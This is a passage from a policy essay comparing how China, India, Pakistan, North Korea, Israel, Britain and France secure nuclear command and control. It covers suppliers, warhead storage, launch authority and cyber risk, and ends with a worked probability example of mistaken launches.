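If it is right, China is taking on the danger from false warning data that Borja sees in American policy. The Soviet Union faced this danger in September 1983, when its warning satellites, in full service for about a year, reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. The satellites had apparently mistaken reflected sunlight for rocket engines.

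Chinese companies are also working on AI vulnerability discovery. Tuncdogan notes that one of them, 360 Digital Security Group, has reported significant progress with its own system. Unlike Britain, China can therefore search its code without showing it to a foreign company.

### The newer nuclear states

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998 and set up formal command organizations in the following years. Neither had a launch network from the 1970s to preserve. Pakistan's military announced in 2012 that it had a computerized network to support strategic command and give leaders a continuous picture of their forces. There is very little public evidence of what the network runs on or who supplied it.

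Both countries have relied mainly on physical protection. Outside specialists believe that for many years they kept warheads separate from missiles in peacetime, as Borja and Ramana recommend for the United States. Pakistan also says its weapons require codes. Outsiders cannot verify either claim.

An accident in March 2022 showed why such barriers matter. India mistakenly fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan during maintenance. The missile carried no warhead, and nobody died. India blamed its crew for departing from procedure and dismissed three officers. The BrahMos unit was not part of India's nuclear command, but the accident is strong evidence that a launch can happen without orders, enemy action or hacking.

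Storing warheads separately from missiles is becoming harder. India now has missile submarines, and a submarine on patrol is of little use as a deterrent unless its missiles already carry warheads. India also keeps some newer land-based missiles in sealed canisters, which makes it easier to store them with warheads attached. As these forces grow, both countries will need to rely more on codes, crews and software.

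North Korea's forces are newer still. American officials had sought ways to disrupt its missiles with cyberattacks since at least 2014, and some reports attributed a series of failed tests to those efforts. CSIS acknowledges that there is no concrete evidence of this, and Abaimov and Ingram add that several analysts thought the failure rate was normal for new missiles. North Korean engineers may not know whether cyberattacks caused the failures either, but suspicion alone could lead them to check their suppliers more carefully.

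In 2022 North Korea adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear weapons. It also requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The text is public, but nobody outside the country knows what equipment or instructions would carry it out. State media said in 2023 that the military had practiced with a nuclear command system it called a "trigger".

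Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and it has published nothing about who could order their use or how. Outsiders estimate that it has about 90 warheads and could deliver them by aircraft, land-based missiles and possibly German-built submarines. It has installed its own command and communications equipment on its F-35s, but nobody has shown that those aircraft have a nuclear role. There is no sound basis for ranking the security of Israel's nuclear command and control against that of other states.

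### Suppliers, age and authority

Buying technology abroad, like buying commercial parts, spreads design costs over several forces. Britain has title to 58 Trident missiles. If it had designed its own missile at a hypothetical cost of $10 billion, the design would have added about $170 million to the cost of each one. France accepts the cost of designing its own weapons so that no other government can withdraw support or learn their details.

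However, domestic supply only determines who has power over the supplier, and doesn't ensure good work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American intelligence had found Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silo lids that did not open properly, and blamed corruption. The officials were anonymous, so the details are uncertain. But a buyer who must use one domestic company has few alternatives if its work is bad.

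The age of a country's equipment makes less difference than the American debate might suggest. The newer nuclear states could have built small, simple networks from the start, but there is no sign that Pakistan did. Britain put new computers in the submarines it inherited. Its most useful protections are requiring several days' notice to fire and keeping its missiles untargeted, which are policies a country could adopt with equipment of any age.

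Launch authority matters more because it determines what happens when a network fails. A British submarine commander who hears nothing from home begins a long series of checks. French crews would wait for an order from a second transmitter. Russia's Perimeter system would pass the decision to a few officers. North Korea's law calls for an immediate strike.

Suppose two countries use the same software, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a cyberattack cutting its leaders off from their forces. If such a failure leads to a mistaken launch 1 time in 1,000 in the first country and 1 time in 10 in the second, the chance of a mistaken launch over 50 years is about 0.05 percent in the first and about 5 percent in the second.
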